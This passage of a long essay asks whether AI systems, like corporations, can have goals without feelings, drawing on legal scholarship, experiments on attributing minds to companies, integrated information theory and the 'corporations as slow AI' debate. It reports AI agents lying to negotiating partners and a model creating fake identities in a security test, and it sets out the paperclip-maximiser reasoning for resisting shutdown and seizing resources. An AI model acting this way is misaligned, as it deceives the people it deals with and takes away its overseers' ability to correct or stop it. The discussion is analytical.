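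In another experiment, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the software environment kept breaking. Files were missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials the agent never swapped the task for a different one, even when it gave up, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of fault at once than in the mildest condition. Gervais and Nay think that the severe faults forced it to abandon its first plan instead of patching it, for example by switching to another programming language.

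This is fair evidence of a goal by Bennett's unity condition, because the aim of building the server ties together many otherwise unrelated actions. But the goal was in the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent had any aims of its own. It also covered only one kind of task. Gervais and Nay left most of the design, running and first evaluation of both experiments to Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The negotiations are more worrying, because agents chose dishonest means to an end that people had given them.

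Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat such conduct as intentional without deciding whether the machine has a mind, because legal intention has never simply meant what goes on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

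They propose that courts consider five factors:

- how much the system does on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps to a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable the users are.

Only the first two are evidence about goals. A chatbot doesn't acquire a stronger intention when its users are children, although there may be a stronger case for making its owner pay for the harm it does. Gervais and Nay accept that the same system might count as acting intentionally in a claim for compensation but not in a criminal trial, and they regard this as an advantage.

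A court would not attribute criminal intent to an AI system, because the system can't be a proper object of blame or punishment. It could instead ask whether the people who released the system were reckless. The more evidence there is that AI agents work around obstacles and mislead the other side in a negotiation, the harder it becomes for a company to claim it did not know that its own agent might do so.

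In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue, by contrast, that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company could therefore escape it by using a program to do a person's job. They mainly propose applying objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design and use the programs.

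Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a politician's crimes and it invents several. American law protects people who criticise public figures unless they knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot knew or was reckless. They would treat it like a product with a defective design and ask whether its makers took reasonable care to test it, filter its output and warn users. The usual reason for examining a human speaker's state of mind is that people who fear being sued may keep quiet about things worth saying, but a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

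The two proposals are closer than Gervais and Nay suggest when they cite this article as an example of denying on metaphysical grounds that AI can have intentions. Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Under both proposals, a human being or a company pays. The firm whose AI agent lied about its budget would probably lose under either.

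### Companies that AI systems would run

Other proposals would make an AI system, or something it controls, answerable in its own right. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) quotes a summary of more recent developments. President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them, while legislators in a few American states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei by asking how anyone could hold an AI agent accountable when it has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

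*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could make contracts, appear in court and hold property, so it would have money to lose. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate that investigators could trace to a registered human owner.

Arbel and colleagues think that holding owners liable isn't enough. If a shop worker murders people, the law may sometimes hold the employer liable, but it also needs to deter the worker, who is best placed to prevent the crime. Owners likewise won't be able to foresee or watch everything their AI systems do. But to deter an AI system, a court has to penalise the right one, which is difficult when dozens of copies and helpers work on a task and then vanish.

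The A-corp's bank account is meant to solve this. Almost any goal requires computing power and money, so the AI systems in charge would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep control from other systems that might spend the company's resources on different goals. A-corps that failed to do so would tend to run out of money and close. This is Alchian's selection argument again, and it has the same limitation, because a badly run A-corp could survive for years if it stayed solvent.

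Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that a machine can't fear a fine by arguing that a fine can deter a system that feels nothing, as long as the system predicts the fine and paying it would get in the way of its goal. They use "want" only to describe behaviour. Their reply is sound but limited, because it makes deterrence depend on the details of the goal. For example, the threat that a court will empty its account next year would not deter a system whose only task finishes tonight.

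Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so at present. He worries mainly that people would use them to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Companies already limit their owners' liability, and he thinks giving AI developers similar protection would make matters worse. People could abuse an A-corp in the same way unless the law required it to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do.

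Chesterman also thinks the comparison with companies fails, because companies are made up of people to whom their decisions can ultimately be traced, whereas even an AI system's creators may be unable to explain what it did. The ferry trial shows that a court can't always convict someone even when a company's failures are traced to its people. But Sheen could at least question managers and crew about what they had known. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan similarly argues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, including Hindu idols and rivers as well as corporations, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace.

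One of Chesterman's alternatives is to let AI systems act for people in limited areas such as trading and logistics, but never in the systems' own names. Some existing law is more permissive. Gervais and Nay report that in several American states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

Rajagopalan also holds that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates", which Arbel and colleagues deny. Researchers could test the claim by giving AI systems money to manage and a profitable way to break a rule, then varying the fine and the chance of getting caught.

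## Whether a company feels anything

The argument from precedent depends on whether companies feel anything, because it uses them as examples of things that have goals but no feelings. Few people think a company can be in pain. Experiments on how people talk about companies appear to confirm this, but the results are harder to interpret than they first seem. Some philosophers argue that a large organisation might have experiences.

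### What people will say about Acme Corporation

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published experiments on which mental states people are willing to ascribe to a company. In one, participants rated ten sentences about an invented company called Acme from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed beliefs, intentions and similar states to Acme, and the other five ascribed states that philosophers normally think require experience, such as joy, pain and vividly imagining a purple square. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the beliefs and intentions, and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the experiences.

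Knobe and Prinz concluded that people have an everyday concept of experience and don't apply it to companies. If they are right, ordinary speakers already treat companies as things that want but don't feel, which would support the argument from precedent.

Sytsma and Machery found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They asked another 22 people to rate sentences about things Acme might do. The table shows some of the average ratings from both groups.

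| Acme Corporation... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 5.8 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| is getting depressed | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| is building a new factory | 6.7 |
| has insomnia | 2.0 |
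| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

The burrito sentence sounds weird because companies don't eat. Sytsma and Machery suggest that "Acme is experiencing great joy" sounds weird for a similar reason, since a company can't smile, laugh or wag its tail. Participants could therefore reject the sentence without having an opinion on whether there is something it is like to be Acme.

Knobe and Prinz argued that a company could behave much as a depressed person does. In their example, Microsoft runs short of cash, one department warns the others, and they all stop their projects to think about what they might have done wrong. Sytsma and Machery reply that nobody has shown that participants imagine anything like this when they read about Acme. People also associate depression with bodily symptoms that companies don't have, such as headaches and lost sleep.

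Another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments involved a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people answered 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair looks no more like a human being than a company does, so Knobe and Prinz thought people might be reluctant to ascribe feelings to anything made up of other agents. But the chair also behaves like an individual. It makes plans and requests, and it complains when people carry out its requests badly. An AI system that talks with its users is more like the chair than like Acme in this respect, so people who refuse to ascribe feelings to companies may still ascribe them to AI.

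### Being upset and feeling upset

A further experiment by Knobe and Prinz seemed to avoid the problem of behaviour by comparing two ways of describing the same company. People gave "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" an average rating of 5.3, but gave "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" only 1.9. The results for regret were similar. People seemed willing to accept that a company was upset as long as nobody said it felt anything.

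Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" said what Acme was upset about. When they repeated the experiment with that phrase moved to the sentences with "feeling", the result reversed, although the reversal was not statistically significant for regret and only marginally significant for being upset. The philosopher Adam Arico, in his work on context effects, raised the related worry that the information around a mental word influences how natural it sounds.

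However, Sytsma and Machery's sentences also differed in two ways at once. Neither experiment is a clean test, but together they cover all the combinations:

| | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| Upset about the court's recent ruling | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Upset | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Regret about a recent decision | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Regret | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Leaving out the phrase lowers the rating every time, perhaps partly because "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely grammatical. But adding "feeling" also lowers it every time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different participants in different experiments, but it suggests that Knobe and Prinz exaggerated a real effect.

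The effect disappeared in a third study by Sytsma and Machery. They told 48 students about a stockbroker who defines depression as slowing down in response to a bad situation and using the time to rethink. The broker says Acme is in this state, then concludes either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0. The study had a good chance of detecting a big difference but could easily have missed a small one.

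Culture also seems to affect how readily people attribute experiences to groups. In a 2010 study, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared people in the United States and Hong Kong. People in both places were more willing to attribute experiences to individuals than to groups, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. List quotes their conclusion in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015): the intuition that groups have no experiences is "to some extent, culturally specific".

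### Acme or the people at Acme

"The class was bored" normally means that the pupils were bored. People may understand "Acme believes that its profit margin will soon increase" in the same way, as a remark about the people who work there. *Thinking things and feeling things* (Phelan, Arico and Nichols, 2013) examines the experiments that seemed to show people ascribing thoughts but not feelings to companies. It concludes that people generally read such sentences as ascribing mental states to various members of the group.

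This reading could explain the ratings without any theory about what companies lack. It is much harder to believe that several people at Acme are all in excruciating pain, or all picturing a purple square, than that they expect higher profits.

If "Acme wants to change its image" is shorthand for what Acme's managers want, the goal belongs to people, who have feelings. Ordinary speech about companies would then give no precedent for saying that a system without feelings has goals.

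This reading doesn't fit some company goals, such as the worker-owned company's plan to buy a safety guard, which none of its owners favoured. Researchers could describe this case to participants and ask whether the company intends to buy the guard. Anyone who said yes would have to be talking about something other than the owners' individual preferences.

What most speakers mean also doesn't settle what is true. Whales weren't fish even when most people called them fish. List argues for group agents on the grounds that social scientists need them to explain how firms behave, and his argument would be just as strong if everyone outside social science used company names as shorthand for staff. But the argument from precedent was attractive because it seemed to require only what people already say. If it has to rely on List's argument instead, it is open to the same doubts about whether social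 scientists could explain firms' behavior equally well in terms of their members.

### Could the United States be conscious?

None of these experiments tests whether companies have experiences. In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He meant that the country would have its own stream of experience, in addition to those of its people.

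Kramer summarises the argument in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. Materialists hold that experience depends on how matter is organised, because a brain contains much the same chemical elements as chicken soup. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious, and they would probably say the same of aliens who had very different bodies but behaved much as we do.

Suppose an alien's thinking takes place throughout its body, and it can detach parts of itself that go on exchanging signals with the rest. If the parts work together exactly as before, it would be strange for the alien to lose consciousness merely because of the gaps between them. The United States also consists of separate parts that exchange information. List reports that Schwitzgebel also points to the country's ability to monitor itself and its long history of responding to its surroundings in sophisticated ways.

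One objection is that the parts of the United States are conscious, whereas neurons are not. Hilary Putnam once stipulated that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel it. Kramer replies that this assumes the answer, and cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. If a tiny conscious creature took over the job of one neuron in your brain, Putnam's rule would imply that either you or the creature had stopped being conscious, even though you were both working normally.

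### Measuring how far a system holds together

List accepts that companies can be conscious in one sense. In this sense, an organisation is aware of a fact if it has registered it and can use and report it, as the FBI may be aware of a piece of evidence. List adds that his university in effect falls asleep during vacations and wakes up only for an emergency, such as a scandal in the press. But these facts about how an organisation works leave open whether it experiences anything.

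To decide whether a company feels anything, List needs a principle that links how a system works to whether it has experiences. Several candidates would include companies. If every agent had experiences, companies would have them, but thermostats might too. If experience required thoughts about one's own mental states, a company could qualify by keeping track of its own beliefs, but many animals probably wouldn't qualify. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information from specialised parts of a system and shares it with the whole. A company could have such an exchange, although List doubts that the theory explains experience in addition to awareness.

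List bases his own argument on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory holds that a system's level of experience increases with a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how much the parts of a system depend on each other. List uses a simplified version:

1. Describe the system as a set of components, each of which is on or off, with rules that determine its next state.
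2. Divide the components into two groups, A and B.
3. Fix the current state of A, set B at random, and measure how uncertain this makes A's next state. The average over all the states A could start in, in bits, is EI(B→A).
4. Do the same in the other direction to get EI(A→B).
5. Find the division for which EI(B→A) + EI(A→B), divided by the number of components in the smaller group, is lowest. Φ is the sum of the two EI values for that division.

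If two switches each copy the other's last position, setting one at random makes the other's next position equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in the other direction, so Φ is 2. If each switch instead reverses its own position regardless of the other's, Φ is 0.

Four switches can form two separate pairs, with copying only inside each pair. Each pair then has a Φ of 2, but the four together have a Φ of 0, because separating the pairs cuts no connections. A company whose two departments never communicated would also have a Φ of 0 as a whole, however busy each department was.

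Two kinds of evidence support the theory. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute nothing to consciousness, and the theory's supporters think it is much less integrated. Also, when researchers send a magnetic pulse through a conscious person's skull, it sets off a complex pattern of activity across much of the cortex. In unconscious people, the response either stays local or is widespread but uniform.

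List gives three reasons to think that Φ is low in companies, courts and states:

- Many large organisations consist of fairly self-contained units that depend on each other much less than their own parts do.
- Even a board of directors would keep working in a reasonably orderly way if a random process replaced some of its members.
- Most of the information processing happens inside individual people, and comparatively little happens through the connections between them.

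List concludes that a typical group's Φ would be far below that of a rat or mouse. Nobody has calculated it, which would require a complete wiring diagram of the organisation and probably an impractical amount of computing. His reasons also differ in strength. If most of the processing happens inside people, a company is less integrated than its employees, but it could still be more integrated than a mouse.

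List's argument assumes only that a high Φ is necessary for a high level of experience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a number-crunching system that would have a very high Φ but doesn't seem at all conscious. His example counts against the theory's claim that a high Φ is sufficient, but not against List's argument.

Under the theory's exclusion postulate, when one system is part of another, only the level with the highest Φ has experiences. People presumably have a higher Φ than the companies they work for, so the postulate implies that a company feels nothing, even if its own Φ is substantial. Block's example of the creature in the brain is a problem for this postulate too.

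List's argument fits well with the example of the three judges. Suppose they vote by secret ballot and a clerk works out the verdict. Information flows from the judges to the verdict but not back, and systems that work in only one direction have a low or zero Φ. The court can therefore reach a verdict that most of its members reject without the integration that experience requires under the theory.

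### Platoons, tennis partners and mild consciousness

Kramer thinks List has described only some kinds of group. Soldiers in a platoon constantly tell each other where the enemy is and what supplies are left, so their actions depend heavily on one another. If a random process replaced one player in a doubles match, the partner would have to cover the whole court. Long-term couples often rely on each other to remember things, so neither person alone knows everything the couple knows.

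These are good counterexamples to the claim that no group is tightly integrated, but none of them is a company. Kramer argues that when a company acts as a whole, it combines the information relevant to that action from departments such as sales, accounting and manufacturing. But Φ, as List defines it, depends on how every component affects every other, whether or not those effects are relevant to a given action. A sales department that matters greatly to one decision may therefore add little to the company's Φ if it mostly works alone.

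Kramer also rejects the exclusion postulate, which leads to another problem. If a group's experience combines its members' experiences, it is hard to see how those experiences fit together. The philosopher Sam Coleman imagines one person who sees only red and another who sees only blue. Nobody could have both experiences at once, since each excludes the other colour. Kramer answers that an experience can change when it becomes part of a larger one without changing for the person who originally had it. If one soldier hears a loud noise while another hears silence, Kramer thinks the platoon would probably hear the noise, because its task requires it to react to noises.

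On this account, a group's experience would be intermittent and limited to what its task requires. A platoon might see and hear but have no sense of touch, and a company would be unconscious when its staff were not at work. Kramer defends this mainly as a possibility, so the account gives little reason to think any particular company feels something today.

Pettit also defends a kind of group consciousness in "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018). In *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Schwitzgebel finds it unclear exactly what Pettit is committed to. Pettit hopes for something substantial enough to interest philosophers but not too "challenging and mysterious". If he means something close to List's awareness, his view is compatible with the argument from precedent, because a company can track and report its own beliefs without feeling anything. If he means experience, even very mild experience,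 he disputes the argument's second premise.

### Anger at something that can't feel sorry

Some philosophers who are confident that companies feel nothing draw a conclusion that seems to help the objector. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that:

1. Companies and similar groups are not capable of experience.
2. Anything incapable of experience has no mind.
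3. Anything without a mind can't be accountable.
4. So companies and similar groups can't be accountable.

Baddorf uses "accountability" to mean being a suitable target for the anger people feel towards somebody who has wronged them. A victim who feels this anger wants an apology and better behaviour, but also wants the offender to feel something of what it was like to be treated that way, which a company can't do if it feels nothing.

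Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something that works like guilt, an internal disturbance that could make it notice what it has done, apologise and change its ways. Baddorf replies that a gym teacher can produce all these effects by embarrassing a pupil who is playing badly but has done nothing morally wrong. The company's disturbance therefore leaves out what is special about moral anger, the demand that the offender feel the victim's hurt.

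This limits which kinds of blame make sense, but Baddorf argues that people can still criticise a company's judgement, despise its character and penalise it. Courts can treat companies much as they do now.

Baddorf's argument is also compatible with companies having goals. He accepts that companies have states that are about things, and that these states may play the same roles as a person's beliefs and desires. In his view, their meaning is derivative. A company's state counts as an intention to open a factory because an ideal observer would find that interpretation useful, while a person's conscious thought is about a factory in its own right. He thinks this difference matters for accountability, since nobody deserves anger merely because it is useful to treat them as deserving it.

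Someone whose river the factory pollutes has little reason to care whether the company's intention is derivative. Either way, the company will look for another site if the council refuses permission and hire a lawyer if the neighbours sue. The same would be true of an AI system that worked around an attempt to shut it down.

Baddorf's case for the first step, that companies feel nothing, is fairly brief. He appeals to intuition and to ordinary ethics. He argues that if companies could feel, the pain it might cause them would be a reason not to injure them, and hardly anyone thinks this way. But people have often ignored the pain of creatures that could certainly feel it, so their lack of concern for companies is weak evidence that companies feel nothing.

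### If companies do feel

If Schwitzgebel's conclusion is true and extends to large companies, the moral consequences could be serious. List and Pettit think that an oil company should answer for its spills but have only those rights that serve individual people. List thinks his argument that groups have little or no experience supports this view. If companies had experiences comparable to those of animals, a regulator might have to consider whether breaking up a company would hurt the company itself, as well as its staff and shareholders.

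If companies turned out to have feelings, the argument from precedent would lose its most familiar example of a thing with a goal but no feelings. It could still use Pettit's bottle robot, but far fewer people are familiar with that example. Companies would still support a more modest claim, that people can learn what a thing is trying to achieve, and protect themselves against it, while unsure whether it feels anything. Economists predicted how firms would respond to taxes, and judges decided what banks knew, without first finding out whether companies have experiences. Those predictions and verdicts would not need correcting.

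The objector would gain little by showing that companies feel something. The objection to "the AI system wants to avoid being switched off" assumes that a computer program feels nothing. That assumption is harder to defend if a company can feel because its parts exchange information in the right way, since the parts of a computer system exchange information too. Integrated information theory might distinguish companies from computers, because Φ depends on a system's physical connections, and a company might have a higher Φ than a computer that behaved in the same way. But an objector who relied on the theory to show that computers feel nothing would also have to answer List's reasons for thinking that companies feel next to nothing.

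## The claim that corporations are slow AI

The argument from precedent uses companies to show how an AI system could have a goal without feeling anything. Several writers have reversed the comparison, using the idea of a dangerous AI system to explain what is wrong with companies. The science fiction writer Charles Stross describes corporations as very old, very slow AIs, and other critics of the technology industry call them "slow AI". Some of these writers also think fears about AI are misplaced, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison.

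### Machines made of people

The comparison is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the early 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* against letting a machine make decisions before people had examined how it would make them. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for a sum of money and then receives exactly that amount from his son's employer, as consolation for the son's death at the factory.

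Wiener thought that a decision-making machine that can't learn would be as literal-minded as the monkey's paw. He compared a machine that can learn to the angry genie that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*. Such a machine can go beyond its instructions, but nothing guarantees that people would accept its decisions.

He then applied both warnings to organisations. When an organisation uses people only as "cogs and levers and rods", he argued, it matters little that its parts are flesh and blood. His examples were government bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. Suppose a hospital orders its departments to cut waiting times, and one department complies by keeping difficult patients off its list. Every clerk may understand the purpose of the order, but the hospital still gets a result that meets the order's wording without achieving that purpose.

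Wiener thought the machines of his day were far too crude to take control of humanity. He worried more that some people would use machines to control others, or that political leaders would adopt methods as indifferent to human beings as if a machine had devised them.

### A textbook definition of an agent

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) compared corporations with the definition of an agent in a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Under this definition, an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors, such as a robot's cameras, and acting on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors.

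Kuipers argued that a corporation is an intelligent agent because it has goals, plans how to achieve them and uses its resources to carry out the plans. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. Sometimes it reasons by following fixed business procedures. At other times one person proposes a decision, and colleagues check it against the company's priorities before anyone acts.

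The textbook definition is easier to meet than List's because it doesn't mention motivational states. Even Pettit's sunflower might meet it, since it detects the sun and turns to face it. Kuipers's case therefore depends less on the definition than on the details he gives about goals and plans.

Kuipers accepted that a tiny company is indistinguishable from the person who created it. But Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which Kuipers thought would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. Jobs lost a political struggle with other managers, but Kuipers argued that this struggle was also how Apple made its decision, much as competition between neurons can settle what a person does. Moen would object that managers, unlike neurons, have aims of their own.

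Kuipers thought it unlikely that corporations are conscious, and he saw this as a reason to worry about them. Many selfish acts are legal, but people may stop committing them because others' disapproval makes them feel ashamed or guilty. A corporation that can feel neither shame nor guilt may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, or lobby to change the law. Kuipers suggested that corporations should make use of their members' moral sense. He argued that American law leaves room for this, because directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this as serving shareholders' long-term interests.

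Even so, Kuipers believed that the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was very small. He pointed out that corporations compete to survive, and that this selection gives them a drive to keep going, whereas a robot may or may not have one, depending on its design. This is a good reason not to assume that every AI system will want to avoid being switched off, but it doesn't show that none will.

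### The paperclip maximiser

Stross bases his version of the comparison on a thought experiment that Sci Phi Journal's *Our Children, Our Gods* (2025) credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It imagines an extremely capable AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The system ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips. If one plan would produce a million and harm nobody, and another would produce a million and one but destroy a town, it chooses the second.
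2. Metal, energy and money all help to make paperclips, so the system tries to acquire them, even though nobody told it to.
3. If people switched the system off or changed its goal, there would be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them from doing either.
4. No number of paperclips is enough, so the system eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, including the metal that people need.

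The second and third steps are examples of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. None of the steps requires the system to hate people or enjoy making paperclips.

They require the system to be powerful enough to overcome human resistance and to have a fixed goal without a limit. A system whose goal was only a hundred paperclips by Friday would have much less reason to seize anything.

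### What Stross's old AIs want

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017, Stross (2017) said that people had developed artificial intelligence "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844", by which he meant the corporation. In 1844 the British government allowed people to register a company for a fee. Before that, Stross explained, founding one took a royal charter or an Act of Parliament. The earlier date probably refers to the English trading venture that became the Muscovy Company, one of the first companies with shareholders.

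Stross observed that corporations have goals and pursue them. They can replace their employees one by one, as a body replaces its cells, and can remove a chief executive who damages the business. He then asked, "What do AIs want?"

Elon Musk had been warning about paperclip-maximising AI systems, and Stross thought Musk hadn't noticed that he was running several himself. Stross called the carmaker Tesla a battery maximiser, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats, and described the rocket company SpaceX as a maximiser of the payload sent into orbit. Corporations have different official goals, but they all need revenue, just as mammals need to breathe. One that doesn't make money will go bankrupt or be taken over by a larger rival. Companies usually earn revenue by selling products, but some try to get it by manipulating the rules they operate under, through lobbying or bribery.

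Stross calls revenue both an instrumental goal and a "paperclip-maximizer goal", but his comparison with breathing doesn't quite support the second label, because mammals that have enough air don't try to obtain all of it. Similarly, a company needs enough revenue to survive, but the evidence on whether firms go further and maximise profit is mixed. Stross also said that, unlike the naive picture of a paperclip maximiser, existing corporations pursue several things, including their official purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge at the time.

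His main example was the car. He thought that carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together resembled a paperclip maximiser, though he didn't consider the car industry a pure one. As a side effect of selling cars, this "ecosystem" killed about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents. But a group of industries is more like a market than a company, so the deaths are better evidence of how much harm can occur without anyone wanting it than of a single harmful goal.

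The example also shows that governments can restrain corporations. Stross noted that cars came without seat belts as standard in the 1950s and without crumple zones in the 1970s, and he credited legal regulation with making them safer. But regulation can fail, because regulators often come from the industry they oversee and may serve its interests. Rules can also arrive too late. By the time the European Union's requirement for websites to warn visitors about cookies took effect in 2011, tracking methods that didn't use cookies were already widespread.

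Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon. He expected tools that resembled human intelligence no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. But a 737 still flies, and a system could likewise pursue a goal without being much like a person. The Anthropic model that created fake identities in a cyber-security test didn't need a human-like mind to do so.

### Chiang's strawberry picker

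Ted Chiang, who also writes science fiction, had published a similar comparison earlier the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He used Musk's variant of the paperclip example, in which an AI system whose task is to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields.

Chiang thought that technologists found this believable because they were used to companies that behave in much the same way. A technology start-up aims to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and become a monopoly. When people in Silicon Valley try to imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, they come up with what he called "no-holds-barred capitalism".

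The strawberry picker lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. It can solve problems that no human could, but unlike almost every adult, it has never stopped to consider whether what it is doing is a good idea. Chiang wrote that corporations show the same complete lack of insight. He granted that they don't operate autonomously and that the people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight. But he argued that capitalism erodes this ability by requiring people to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's.

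But insight may not be enough to stop the strawberry picker. Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in anyone's best interests, including its own. The system could understand that people would object, and even predict how many would die, but if its only goal were to grow strawberries, it would use this knowledge only to work around the objections.

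Chiang also suggested a way to test claims about a company's goal. If Facebook existed to connect friends and showed ads only to pay for this, it could sell an ad-free version, as many other app makers did. It didn't, so he concluded that its real goal was to show people ads. In 2023 its parent company started selling an ad-free subscription in Europe to comply with rules there on personal data, so by Chiang's test, advertising may always have been a means to revenue.

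### Three conclusions from one comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discusses the comparison in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason about the world in general.) Miles thinks it is reasonable to treat a corporation as an agent, though doing so simplifies matters. He distinguishes three conclusions that people draw:

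- corporations are the real threat, so people should worry about them instead of AI;
- corporations have turned out well, so AI will too;
- people have learned to govern corporations, and can use what they learned to govern AI.

The first two start from opposite judgements of corporations, so the comparison alone can't support them. The first also requires showing that AI is not a threat, or is a much smaller one. The second assumes that whatever has kept corporations tolerable would work equally well on AI systems, which may be much faster and more capable. It also assumes that corporations have turned out well, which is open to dispute given disasters such as the Herald's.

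Stross and Chiang both lean towards the first conclusion. Stross is also interested in the third, since he uses the history of corporations to learn about newer technology, but his lessons are mostly about how regulation fails. Chiang is more pessimistic. He finds it ironic that people hope to give AI a sense of ethics when society has failed to teach one to corporations and did nothing to make Facebook's and Amazon's goals serve the public good.

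### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in the 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations and future AI systems may have much in common, because both are optimisation processes. An optimisation process reliably pushes outcomes towards a measurable target, with or without a mind. Evolution pushes towards reproductive success, capitalism towards money and politics towards electability.

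Such a process can contain knowledge that it doesn't act on. Facebook's staff know that people value their offline friendships, so in a sense the company "knows" it too, but it has no incentive to act on it. Alexander expected a superintelligent AI to be in a similar position. This is also an answer to Chiang's point about insight, because a system that understands what people value may still not pursue it.

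Alexander mainly objected that Chiang treated the resemblance as evidence that fears about AI are absurd. He compared this to arguing that, since fusion power plants would resemble stars, stars are the real fusion power plants and nobody will ever build one. If two things work by the same mechanism, the existence of one makes the other more plausible. By the same reasoning, seeing a company maximize revenue at the expense of everything else should make it easier to imagine a computer system doing the same with its target.

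Alexander also rejected Chiang's psychological explanation, that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless themselves. He compared it to an amateur therapist who hears a patient say she thinks her husband hates their children, decides that she is really describing her own feelings, and is shocked to learn that the husband is abusing the children. The explanation also fits the history poorly, since Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed the argument before Silicon Valley took an interest in it.

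Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point. One of them, komponisto, commented at Slate Star Codex that Chiang was really arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that technology billionaires give for fearing AI. That argument works whether or not their fears are justified, so Chiang didn't need to refute them.

This is a fair account of most of the essay, which Chiang ends by urging companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. But he also wrote that although the fears are probably genuine, this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and he said he worried far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Alexander's reply is a good answer to those remarks, but it doesn't address Chiang's criticism of companies.

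Chiang's one argument about AI itself was that the idea of superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand. Another of Alexander's readers pointed out that a powerful system whose only goal was to prove theorems would try to turn the atoms in people's bodies into more of its own brain. This is another example of instrumental convergence. Stross had already explained why companies that sell beer and life insurance all pursue revenue. If he is right, systems with very different final goals may behave alike in the ways that matter most to the people around them.

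### What the comparison concedes

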